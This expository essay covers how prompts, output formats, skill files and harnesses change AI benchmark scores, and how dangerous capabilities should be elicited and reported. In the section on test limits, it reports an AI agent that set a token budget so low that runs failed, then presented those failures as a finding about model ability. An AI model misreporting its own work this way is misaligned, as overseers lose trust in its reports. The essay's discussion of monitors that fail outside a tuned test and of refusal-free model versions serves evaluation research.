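The first three versions of SkillBoost's BFCL skill carry a similar risk because they include the instruction "Do not explain or narrate. Just call the functions." These tasks can require several calls in the right order, and thinking mode was off here too. The fourth version drops the instruction but also changes several other rules, so we can't tell from the scores whether the instruction did any harm.

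### Do strict output formats reduce accuracy?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested this on ten models with competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. They compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They defined the format tax as

format tax = accuracy with free-form answers − accuracy with the required format.

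With thinking mode off, all six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) lost accuracy when they had to follow a format. The average loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 points when only the prompt asked for the format, and from 2.3 to 8.7 points when the software also enforced it by blocking any token that would break it. The scoring accepted correct answers even if their format was broken, so these losses mostly reflect wrong answers rather than unreadable ones.

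Lee and colleagues conclude that asking for a format causes most of the harm. On average, accuracy was 61.5 percent for free-form answers, 57.3 percent when a format was requested, and 55.7 percent when it was also enforced. Enforcement raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Asking for LaTeX also lowered the quality of written pieces by 5 to 16 points, and removing the markup before judging made little difference.

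The cause is probably a milder form of what happened with the 18-character answers. Formatted replies were shorter than free-form ones in 71 percent of pairs, and the median reduction across all pairs was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often when reply length changed most, and the rate exceeded 40 percent at the extremes.

Two remedies recovered most of the loss. Letting the model answer freely and then reformatting the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Thinking mode improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. Splitting the work helps here because the second call only rewrites a finished answer. By contrast, GPT-5-nano did worse on optimization problems when it had to extract the data in a separate stage, because the extraction was error-prone.

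Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, even with thinking off. On the logic puzzles, the formats raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy by 7 to 14 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the required template's reasoning field helped the model work through the clues in order. Formats that forbid reasoning can lower accuracy, but one that requires it can have the opposite effect.

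Enforcing a format could still do serious harm. When the software forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. In one reply, the model wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of doing the calculation.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes most of the accuracy loss to enforcement. Asking three models for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and found that enforcement added only about two points to its loss, and the 25-point loss comes from an older model, released in 2024.

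Accuracy drops most clearly when the answer format leaves no room to reason. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved about 60 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems when it reasoned step by step. When it had to submit its answer through a function call, it wrote only the call's inputs and solved 10 percent. A looser format, which required valid JSON but no particular fields, lowered accuracy by 9 points, but that difference could be chance.

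GPT-4o-mini is also a 2024 model. A strict format is probably a small problem for current frontier models as long as they can reason before filling it in, but none of these studies tested the newest models.

### Having the procedure and not carrying it out

Even when a prompt gives the full procedure, a model may not complete it. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models simple arithmetic procedures to follow. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S₁ and S₂, and every later value comes from two earlier ones:

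S_t = S_i ∘ S_j, where ∘ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

For example, if S₁ is 6 and S₂ is 2, the first step might be S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 8 and the next S₄ = S₃ ÷ S₂ = 4. The model has to return the last value. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on 5-step procedures to 20 percent on 95-step procedures.

This decline doesn't fit a constant risk of error at each step. If the risk were constant, a model that completed 63 percent of 5-step procedures would complete almost none with 95 steps (0.63¹⁹ is about 0.0002). The average mixes very different models and tasks. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where repeated multiplication can produce numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰. Some of the failures therefore come from hard arithmetic rather than skipped steps.

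But the models also skipped steps. For Qwen3-4B, the share of replies containing exactly the required number of steps fell by 54 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. The open model gpt-oss-120b often answered near the start of its reply without writing out the steps. Across all models, the share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, and the models almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

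Panda and colleagues also varied the look-back distance, which is how far back a step's inputs can come from. Accuracy fell by 23.85 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the most recent ones. This drop may overstate the effect of distance, because only the short-distance tasks included procedures with a single kind of operation, and mixing operations by itself lowered accuracy by about 22 points.

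The study covers no commercial frontier models, and an agent that can run code would have little trouble with these procedures. Real manuals are harder to turn into code. Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Tasks over Application Manuals*, tested GPT-5 on two jobs that people do with a manual:

- Medical coding: read a hospital discharge summary and list the diagnosis codes, using 120 pages of guidelines, a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes.
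- Federal sentencing: read the facts of a U.S. criminal case and calculate the offense level, which helps determine the recommended sentence.

GPT-5 could search the manuals or browse them with tools. Its best rate of exactly correct answers was 1 percent on medical coding and 15.5 percent on sentencing.

The 1 percent is partly due to strict scoring. A case has about 13 codes on average, and one missing code makes the whole answer wrong. But even the best setup found only 37 percent of the codes. The search-based prompts included the instruction to "prefer conservative omission over guessing", which may have contributed to this. That advice is sensible for a cautious assistant but doesn't suit a test that requires a complete list.

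The reference answers are also open to dispute. Human coders sometimes disagree, and the sentencing answers come from the offense level proposed in a court memorandum, usually the government's.

Soni and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts and labeled each by the first visible mistake. They classed 38 as global inconsistencies, in which the decisions didn't fit together under the manual as a whole. In medical coding, this usually meant the model chose the wrong family of codes early and then proceeded sensibly within it. Another 7 attempts stopped before the procedure was complete, and 5 missed a required element, such as a mandatory reduction.

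A reminder to finish every step might help with the last 12 failures. It would do little for a model that is carefully following the wrong branch. A rule for checking the first choice before continuing might help in that case, but the study didn't test one.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model follows an instruction. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models and found that performance fell by up to 61.8 percent with slight changes to the prompts. Their benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 cases, each with an original prompt and nine "cousins", which are similar requests with small differences. Its main measure, reliable@10, covers all ten versions of a case.

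A large drop on such a measure doesn't mean that the new prompts are much harder. If a model follows each version 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will follow all ten only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), a relative drop of 61 percent. The result is still a warning to anyone who writes skill files, because a rule that works in a handful of trials may fail when a user words the task differently.

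### When instructions help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether skill files help. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from cybersecurity to office work, and a program checks each result. Experts wrote or selected the skills, which can include scripts and reference material as well as instructions. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

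The average probably overstates what a typical skill would do, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. But the gain is better evidence that the skills contain useful procedure than a gain from a file trained on a benchmark's own scores would be, because contributors wrote the skills independently of the tasks and reviewers also rejected skills that gave away a task's answer.

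Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, but this is weak evidence of harm. The largest drop, 7.4 points, is a difference of 4 successes in 54 attempts (18 combinations with three attempts each), which could easily be chance.

In the agents' working records, Li and colleagues found three recurring problems on tasks where agents did worse with a skill: the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy process, replaced a better approach that the agent would otherwise have used, or had the agent use a solver that it couldn't debug. They recommend that a skill state when it applies and offer a lighter alternative.

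Skills with shorter instructions also helped more. Compact instructions raised pass rates by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, while comprehensive documentation raised them by only 0.7. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more. Tasks that need a lot of documentation may be harder, so length isn't necessarily the cause.

The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that models already know more about the usual procedures in software and mathematics. The best skills supplied details that an agent could not infer, such as a working script, the quirks of a data source or the file format that the checking program required, which is again information about the test.

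Agents that had to write their own skill files before starting a task did worse than agents with no skill files. Pass rates fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas expert-written skills raised them by 18 to 25 points in the same harnesses. Some agents never found the files they had written, some used effort on writing them that the task required, and some followed confident but wrong advice.

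In the SkillOpt experiments, by contrast, even small models wrote useful files for themselves after seeing scored attempts. Feedback on what works may matter more than who writes the file, though the SkillsBench agents also had to write the file and do the task in one attempt.

Feedback during the task may also make a written procedure less necessary. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Hugglestone and colleagues (2026) found that written guidance added at most 8.9 points for a hacking agent that got precise feedback from its tools. But the 95 percent interval for that gain, −6.8 to +24.6, includes both zero and the average gain in SkillsBench.

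Instructions are most likely to help when they supply a procedure or fact that the model can't easily infer, and when its usual approach and tools aren't already enough for the task. They should be short, say when they apply, and let the model reason before it answers in the required format. Long calculations are better left to code. The same kind of instruction file can help one model and hurt another, so the developer also needs to compare results with and without the file on the model that will use it, with new tasks and varied wording.

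## Which score should an evaluation report, with or without written instructions?

An evaluation should normally report at least two scores, one with only the default prompt and one with a written procedure, because readers use them for different decisions. Someone who types a request and takes the first answer gets roughly the performance that the first score measures. A company that prepares instructions for its staff can get closer to the second. Safety testers need a third score that measures the most a determined user could get out of the model with many attempts, special software or further training.

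### What each score is for

| Score | Test conditions | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare | The product as shipped, a plain request, one attempt | Can people use it without preparation? |
| Prepared | A procedure that an organization could write and maintain, tested on new cases | Is it worth building a process around the model? |
| Maximum | The best prompts, tools, training and number of attempts that a determined user could afford | Is the model too dangerous to release without safeguards? |

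A benchmark's default prompt only approximates what ordinary users get. They use products with their own system prompts, tools and safeguards, and they can ask follow-up questions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement compares how often several models caused unwanted outcomes while operating a computer. OpenAI ran them all in one generic harness "for a fair comparison", without the protections that Codex and ChatGPT Work users normally have. Astra had the fewest unwanted outcomes, and even fewer with the protections on. The generic harness is the right choice for comparing models, but a Codex customer who wants to know how often Astra will go wrong needs the figure with the protections.

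For the maximum score, the number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. That number matters to a hacker, who can see which attempt worked. It is useless to an accounts clerk, who gets one answer per invoice, can't tell a right one from a wrong one, and needs every answer to be right. Even a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets 12 invoices in a row right only 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²).

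### Why none of them is the true capability

Even without written instructions, a model's score depends on the default prompt, tools, time limit and grader the evaluator chose, and those choices can suit one model better than another. With the default prompt, for example, GPT-5.5 scores below the tiny Qwen3.5-4B on DocVQA.

The maximum has a different problem. Testers never observe it, only the best result so far, which someone else may later beat. A tuned score can also overstate ability if tuning has fitted the procedure to the answer key's conventions.

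A score belongs to a combination of model, prompt, harness, budget and grader. To compare two models, an evaluator has to change the model and hold the rest fixed. The results of Yang and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise. GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, scores 80.2 on DocVQA with a skill file, while GPT-5.5 scores 78.8 without one. The small model seems to be 1.4 points better, but that difference has two parts:

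80.2 − 78.8 = (80.2 − 30.8) + (30.8 − 78.8) = 49.4 − 48.0 = 1.4

The 49.4 is GPT-5.4-nano's gain from the skill file. The −48.0 is the difference between the two models when neither has a file. When both have files, GPT-5.5 leads by 11.0 points. Both comparisons between the models are fair, and which one applies depends on whether the users will have a skill file.

A buyer could still reasonably compare 80.2 with 78.8 when choosing between a cheap model with a ready-made file and an expensive model without one. That comparison ranks the two packages, and is invalid only if someone presents it as a ranking of the models.

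Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a benchmark of freelance projects, where human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17 percent in the Claude Cowork scaffold, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent. The latest round also used stronger scaffolding, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from the model.

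### A harness can raise one score and lower another

GPT-5.5's scores without a skill file don't fit the common view that stronger scaffolding brings out more of what a model can do. The table gives these scores for plain chat and two coding agents, with averages over the five benchmarks that Yang and colleagues ran in all three settings.

| Benchmark | Plain chat | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
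| SearchQA | 77.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| OfficeQA | 33.1 | 38.3 | 57.6 |
| DocVQA | 78.8 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.6 | 35.2 | 40.8 |
| Average | 53.8 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| Average with SkillOpt | 79.6 | 78.8 | 76.9 |

Plain chat and Codex have similar averages, but Codex scores 8.4 points higher on DocVQA and 14.3 points lower on SpreadsheetBench. Skill files also reverse the order of the averages, moving Claude Code from first to last, although the gaps are small enough that I wouldn't read much into the order.

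The spreadsheet scores are the strangest, because a coding agent should be good at editing workbooks by writing code. One possible explanation is that the plain-chat setting on SpreadsheetBench already gives the model up to 30 turns and a working Python environment, so a coding agent adds few new abilities. But it may bring different habits, such as writing live formulas that the grader reads as blank, or saving the result where the grader doesn't check. With skill files, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0 in Codex and 80.4 in Claude Code, so it could do most of the tasks in either.

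This is a hypothesis, and so is the idea that the agents do better on DocVQA because their built-in instructions favour short answers. Claude Code's lead on OfficeQA could come from better file searching, but Codex can also search files and scored only 38.3.

The effect of a procedure also depends on the harness. On OfficeQA, the hand-written file added 33.8 points in plain chat, 8.7 in Claude Code and 1.7 in Codex. The hand-written file for LiveMathematicianBench added 0.8, 3.2 and 13.6 points, in the same order. An evaluator who tested only one harness could have judged either file nearly worthless or very useful, depending on which harness it was.

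Newer models show a similar dependence. MBABench 2.0 is a set of 101 tasks about building financial models in spreadsheets. On the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8 percent in Codex and 7.9 percent in ChatGPT, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.9 percent in Claude Code. Astra's score is therefore either twice Fable 5.1's or equal to it, depending on which OpenAI product Astra ran in. If each task was attempted once, these percentages mean 16 successes against 8, so luck may account for some of the difference.

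### A reporting design

A good report lets readers see what each addition to the prompt contributes. The following design does this with four conditions:

1. Fix the model version, harness, tools, reasoning effort, time or token limit and number of attempts, and publish them.
2. Divide the tasks into a development set and a test set. Nobody who writes or tunes a prompt sees the test set, and neither does any model that helps with the tuning.
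3. Run the bare prompt, and print it word for word.
4. Add the output contract, which states the required form of the answer and serves as the format-only control.
5. Add a generic procedure, meaning ordinary advice such as "find the relevant field and check it", about as long as the tuned file.
6. Replace the generic procedure with one tuned on the development set, after spending the same tuning effort on every model.
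7. For each condition, mark the answer, its form and the location of the evidence separately, and report how often all three are right.
8. Report the cost per task, the cost of tuning and the uncertainty of each score.

Marking the answer separately from its form in step 7 serves the same purpose as canonicalized rescoring. Each condition should differ from the one before it only in the instructions. Chen and colleagues did this by using a fixed template and changing only the block that held the skill.

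Evaluators need to check limits on time and tokens before the run. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra some of its staff's work, including a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human evaluator can easily make the same mistake, and it's hard to spot in a report that gives only scores.

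Equal tuning effort is hard to define because the same budget buys more practice attempts with a cheap model than with an expensive one. I think the simplest rule is to give every model the same number of scored attempts and the same optimizer, provided that the report also gives the cost, which will be higher for expensive models. An optimizer might write rules that suit its own model family, so repeating the tuning with a second optimizer would be a useful check.

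The SkillOpt results show how tuning effort can become unequal by accident. Yang and colleagues apparently didn't search for good settings for the other models in the same way as they did for GPT-5.5. The tuned settings behind three of GPT-5.5's headline scores add 1.5 points to its average, and two leading models often differ by no more than that.

Untouched test items matter because tasks that have been public for a while may have influenced both a model's training and its prompts. The data company Mercor publishes scores on a public set of professional tasks and on its own extended version, which it keeps private. The five models in its listing scored 13 to 27 points lower on the private version. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five, 78.6 percent, and the highest private score, 65.3 percent. Grok 4.6 had the highest public score, 86.0 percent, and came third on the private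 tasks with 61.8 percent. Some of the drop may come from harder tasks, and Mercor has a commercial interest in private tests, but a buyer who relied on the public scores would have ranked Fable 5 last.

The same listing shows why an evaluation should report reasoning effort with the score. Mercor ran the Claude models at "Max", Grok at "xHigh" and Gemini at "High". Each company names its own settings, so these may not represent similar amounts of computing. Time or cost per task is easier to compare. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent, taking about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent, taking about 75 minutes. Even if the scores had been equal, Astra would have been the better choice for many users because it was faster.

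Some benchmarks score different qualities separately. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), combines the share of criteria a model meets with separate comparisons of its analysis and its presentation. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led overall, but Opus 4.8 tied for the lead on presentation. The score also depends on whether it measures the share of criteria met or the share of tasks with every criterion met. Fable 5 met the most criteria but satisfied all of them on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

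A model asked to mark the location of its evidence can read the right cell and still draw the box in the wrong place. Asking for a page number or cell name is safer where the document has them.

### Reading the results for three decisions

The table below shows what such a report could look like, using invented numbers. Two models, A and B, answered 400 invoice questions that were not used in tuning. Both ran in the same harness and had one attempt per question. Scores are percentages, and the last column is the cost per question in cents.

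| Model and condition | Answer right | Form right | Location right | All three right | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, bare prompt | 81 | 52 | 70 | 38 | 1.0 |
| A, with output contract | 82 | 97 | 71 | 66 | 1.0 |
| A, with generic procedure | 86 | 97 | 80 | 75 | 1.4 |
| A, with tuned procedure | 88 | 98 | 84 | 80 | 1.6 |
| B, bare prompt | 84 | 90 | 62 | 52 | 0.6 |
| B, with output contract | 84 | 96 | 62 | 56 | 0.6 |
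| B, with generic procedure | 85 | 96 | 66 | 61 | 0.8 |
| B, with tuned procedure | 93 | 97 | 86 | 82 | 1.0 |

If an office manager wants to give staff a chat assistant but has no time to write instructions, the relevant scores are in the bare rows, which show results without instructions. Format hardly matters, because the staff will read the answers themselves. B gives the right answer slightly more often, but with 400 questions a 3-point difference could easily be chance. A points to the right place more often, 70 percent against 62. If the staff check answers against the invoice, A is probably the better choice, even though a test that required the answer, format and location all to be right would have put A 14 points behind B.

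A second company wants software to copy figures from invoices into its ledger. Each figure must be correct and in the right form, and the auditors want to know where it came from, so the company should use the "all three right" column. If the company will only add a sentence about the output, A scores higher, 66 to 56. If it will tune a procedure, B scores 82 and A scores 80, which is effectively a tie, and B is cheaper.

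At 10,000 invoices a month, with one question each, B would cost $60 less than A but would still leave about 1,800 entries with errors. The cost of checking and fixing those will matter far more than the $60. B also gains 21 points when the tuned procedure replaces the generic one, while A gains only 5, so something specific in B's file accounts for much of its gain. If it's a rule about how these suppliers lay out their invoices, the gain could disappear when the company changes suppliers, so the company should test B on other invoices first.

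In the third case, a safety tester worries that criminals could use a model to extract account details from stolen invoices. Suppose an earlier analysis found that this kind of fraud becomes practical at around 90 percent accuracy. Criminals don't care about form or citations, so the tester should use each model's highest figure in the "answer right" column. B's tuned score of 93 is above the threshold, although its bare score of 84 is below it. A's 88 is only 2 points below the threshold after one round of tuning, which isn't enough to rule out the danger.

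### Two models that tie on an index

Epoch AI provides a real example of scores that are nearly equal by one method and far apart by another. It runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into a single scale, and it also tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index and roughly tied. On the hand-graded tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, as described by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

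The percentages are shares of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. None of the six models tested met it in full on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and have trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is good.

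A month earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent in the hand-graded October test by Hong and colleagues. They were also close on the index, where GPT-6 Astra led by 166 to 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* attributes that lead to a record 170 in mathematics and reports that GPT-6 Astra trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering, which the overall score doesn't reflect.

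A few tasks could account for most of the 17-point gap. The October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November test was about as large, scoring 60 points higher on just three tasks would give Fable 5.2 nearly the whole gap. Epoch also removes tasks once a model can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now use AI for that step. The average therefore describes work that is still hard for models, not everything Epoch does.

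We can't tell how much of the gap comes from procedure. A written rule might stop a model from relying on its first attempt, but it probably wouldn't help the model judge which finding matters. In October, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, so examples were not always enough. For someone choosing a model for work like Epoch's, the hand-graded score is the more useful of the two. Hong and colleagues also stress that a task scored at 65 percent is still a failed task, because a manager would reject or revise such work from an employee.

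### What changes when the ability is dangerous

A bare score that is too low loses the developer some sales for most products, but in safety testing it can lead to the release of a dangerous model. The SkillOpt scores suggest how large the error could be. In Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 35.2 on LiveMathematicianBench without a skill file and 78.4 with one. If these had been questions about making a weapon, and the developer had planned to add safeguards at 50 percent, the bare score would have been too low to trigger them. Part of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, which wouldn't help a weapon-maker, but a tester can't assume that all of it does.

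Skill files make this worse because they are easy to copy. Once someone posts one online, an unskilled user can paste it in and get close to the tuned score, so a tester shouldn't assume that only experts will score that high.

It is somewhat reassuring that training an instruction file requires a way to score attempts. A program can easily check a spreadsheet thousands of times, but a would-be poisoner has no such program for checking a laboratory procedure. A tester with a good grader may therefore get better performance from the model than a real attacker could.

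The opposite error, overestimating a model's ability, matters when people rely on the model to prevent harm. Suppose a company uses one model to watch for dangerous actions by another, and the monitor catches 95 percent of them in a test with a carefully tuned prompt. If the company then shortens the prompt, or the actions differ from those in the test, the monitor may catch far fewer. A tuned procedure can overfit to the test, and users may never load it. A cautious evaluator would use the highest credible score for an ability that could do harm, and a score near the lowest for an ability meant to prevent it.

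### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most explicit rule on elicitation. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarizes the relevant appendix. Companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must minimize the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them during the test. They must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples of such methods include more computing time per answer, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

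A bare score alone could hardly satisfy that rule. The rule covers both misusers and expected use, which is also a reason to report more than one score. The general principle behind it has an exception. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, if a model fails every step of a task even with expert help, a developer could argue that more elaborate tests would add nothing.

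The Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

The Future of Life Institute also compared what eight developers had reported about their elicitation by late 2025:

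| Developer and model | Reported methods |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extended thinking, repeated attempts, tools, prompts revised after studying failures, versions of the model trained to be helpful without refusing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, tools, special training including versions that don't refuse, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" |
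| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent harnesses with reflection loops, tools, 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests, multi-turn prompts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | None mentioned |

Versions that don't refuse matter because a refusal scores zero even if the model has the ability, and attackers often find ways around refusals. The last row shows only that outsiders couldn't tell whether those five companies did any elicitation. OpenAI's report had a milder form of the same problem. It didn't specify which evaluations used special training, scaffolding or prompting, so readers couldn't tell how hard the testers had tried on any particular one.

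For its machine-learning tests, Google DeepMind mentions both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each adds up to about 32 hours, but the shorter runs favour a model that sometimes gets lucky quickly, while the longer ones favour a model that makes steady progress.

Developers' own frameworks can be much less specific. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must include capability evaluations of the models it covers, and Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. The main text doesn't specify which elicitation methods testers must use, how many attempts they must make or when they may stop. Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a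 threshold.

This lets testers adopt better methods as they appear, but it also makes the promise hard for outsiders to check. External review could help. Anthropic has to obtain it when a risk report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The policy calls for reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in the company.

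### When can testers stop?

The main objection to requiring maximum elicitation is that a tester can always try another prompt, another tool or another thousand attempts, so a low score never proves that the model lacks an ability. A critic can dismiss any reassuring result by saying the testers didn't try hard enough, and a developer who wants to release the model has a reason to stop early.

The objection applies only to reassuring results. If a model clearly passes a dangerous-capability test and the procedure didn't give away the answers, the testers can stop, because further elicitation could only raise the score.

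When a score is low, one option is to match the testing effort to a particular attacker, as the EU code does. Anthropic's policy describes potential attackers in enough detail to suggest a budget. For known chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. For new kinds of weapon, the attacker is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Testers could give themselves the resources of such a team and stop when those ran out. But attackers' resources grow when tools get cheaper or someone publishes a good skill file, so testers would need to date the result and repeat the test.

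Another reply is to stop when more effort no longer raises the score. Yang and colleagues give a curve of this kind for GPT-5.5 in plain chat, with more and more of the training items available to the optimizer:

| Training items used | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMathematicianBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 47.5 | 59.1 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 65.9 |
| 40% | 73.5 | 64.8 |
| 80% | 77.6 | 67.0 |
| 100% | 78.0 | 70.5 |

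The SpreadsheetBench curve is nearly flat by the end, at about 78, but that is not GPT-5.5's limit, because the same method reached 85.0 in Codex. On LiveMathematicianBench, where the curve was still rising, the method reached 78.4 in Codex. A plateau is good evidence that one method has stopped producing gains, but testers need to see several quite different methods level off at about the same score before they conclude anything about the model.

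Testers can also leave a margin for abilities they failed to elicit. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous threshold. The margin should depend on how much elicitation has raised similar scores before. GPT-5.5's gains from SkillOpt in plain chat ranged from 9.6 to 39.0 points, so a bare score 5 points below a threshold is no reassurance. A well-tuned score needs a smaller margin, especially if an outside team has tried its own methods and failed to raise it.
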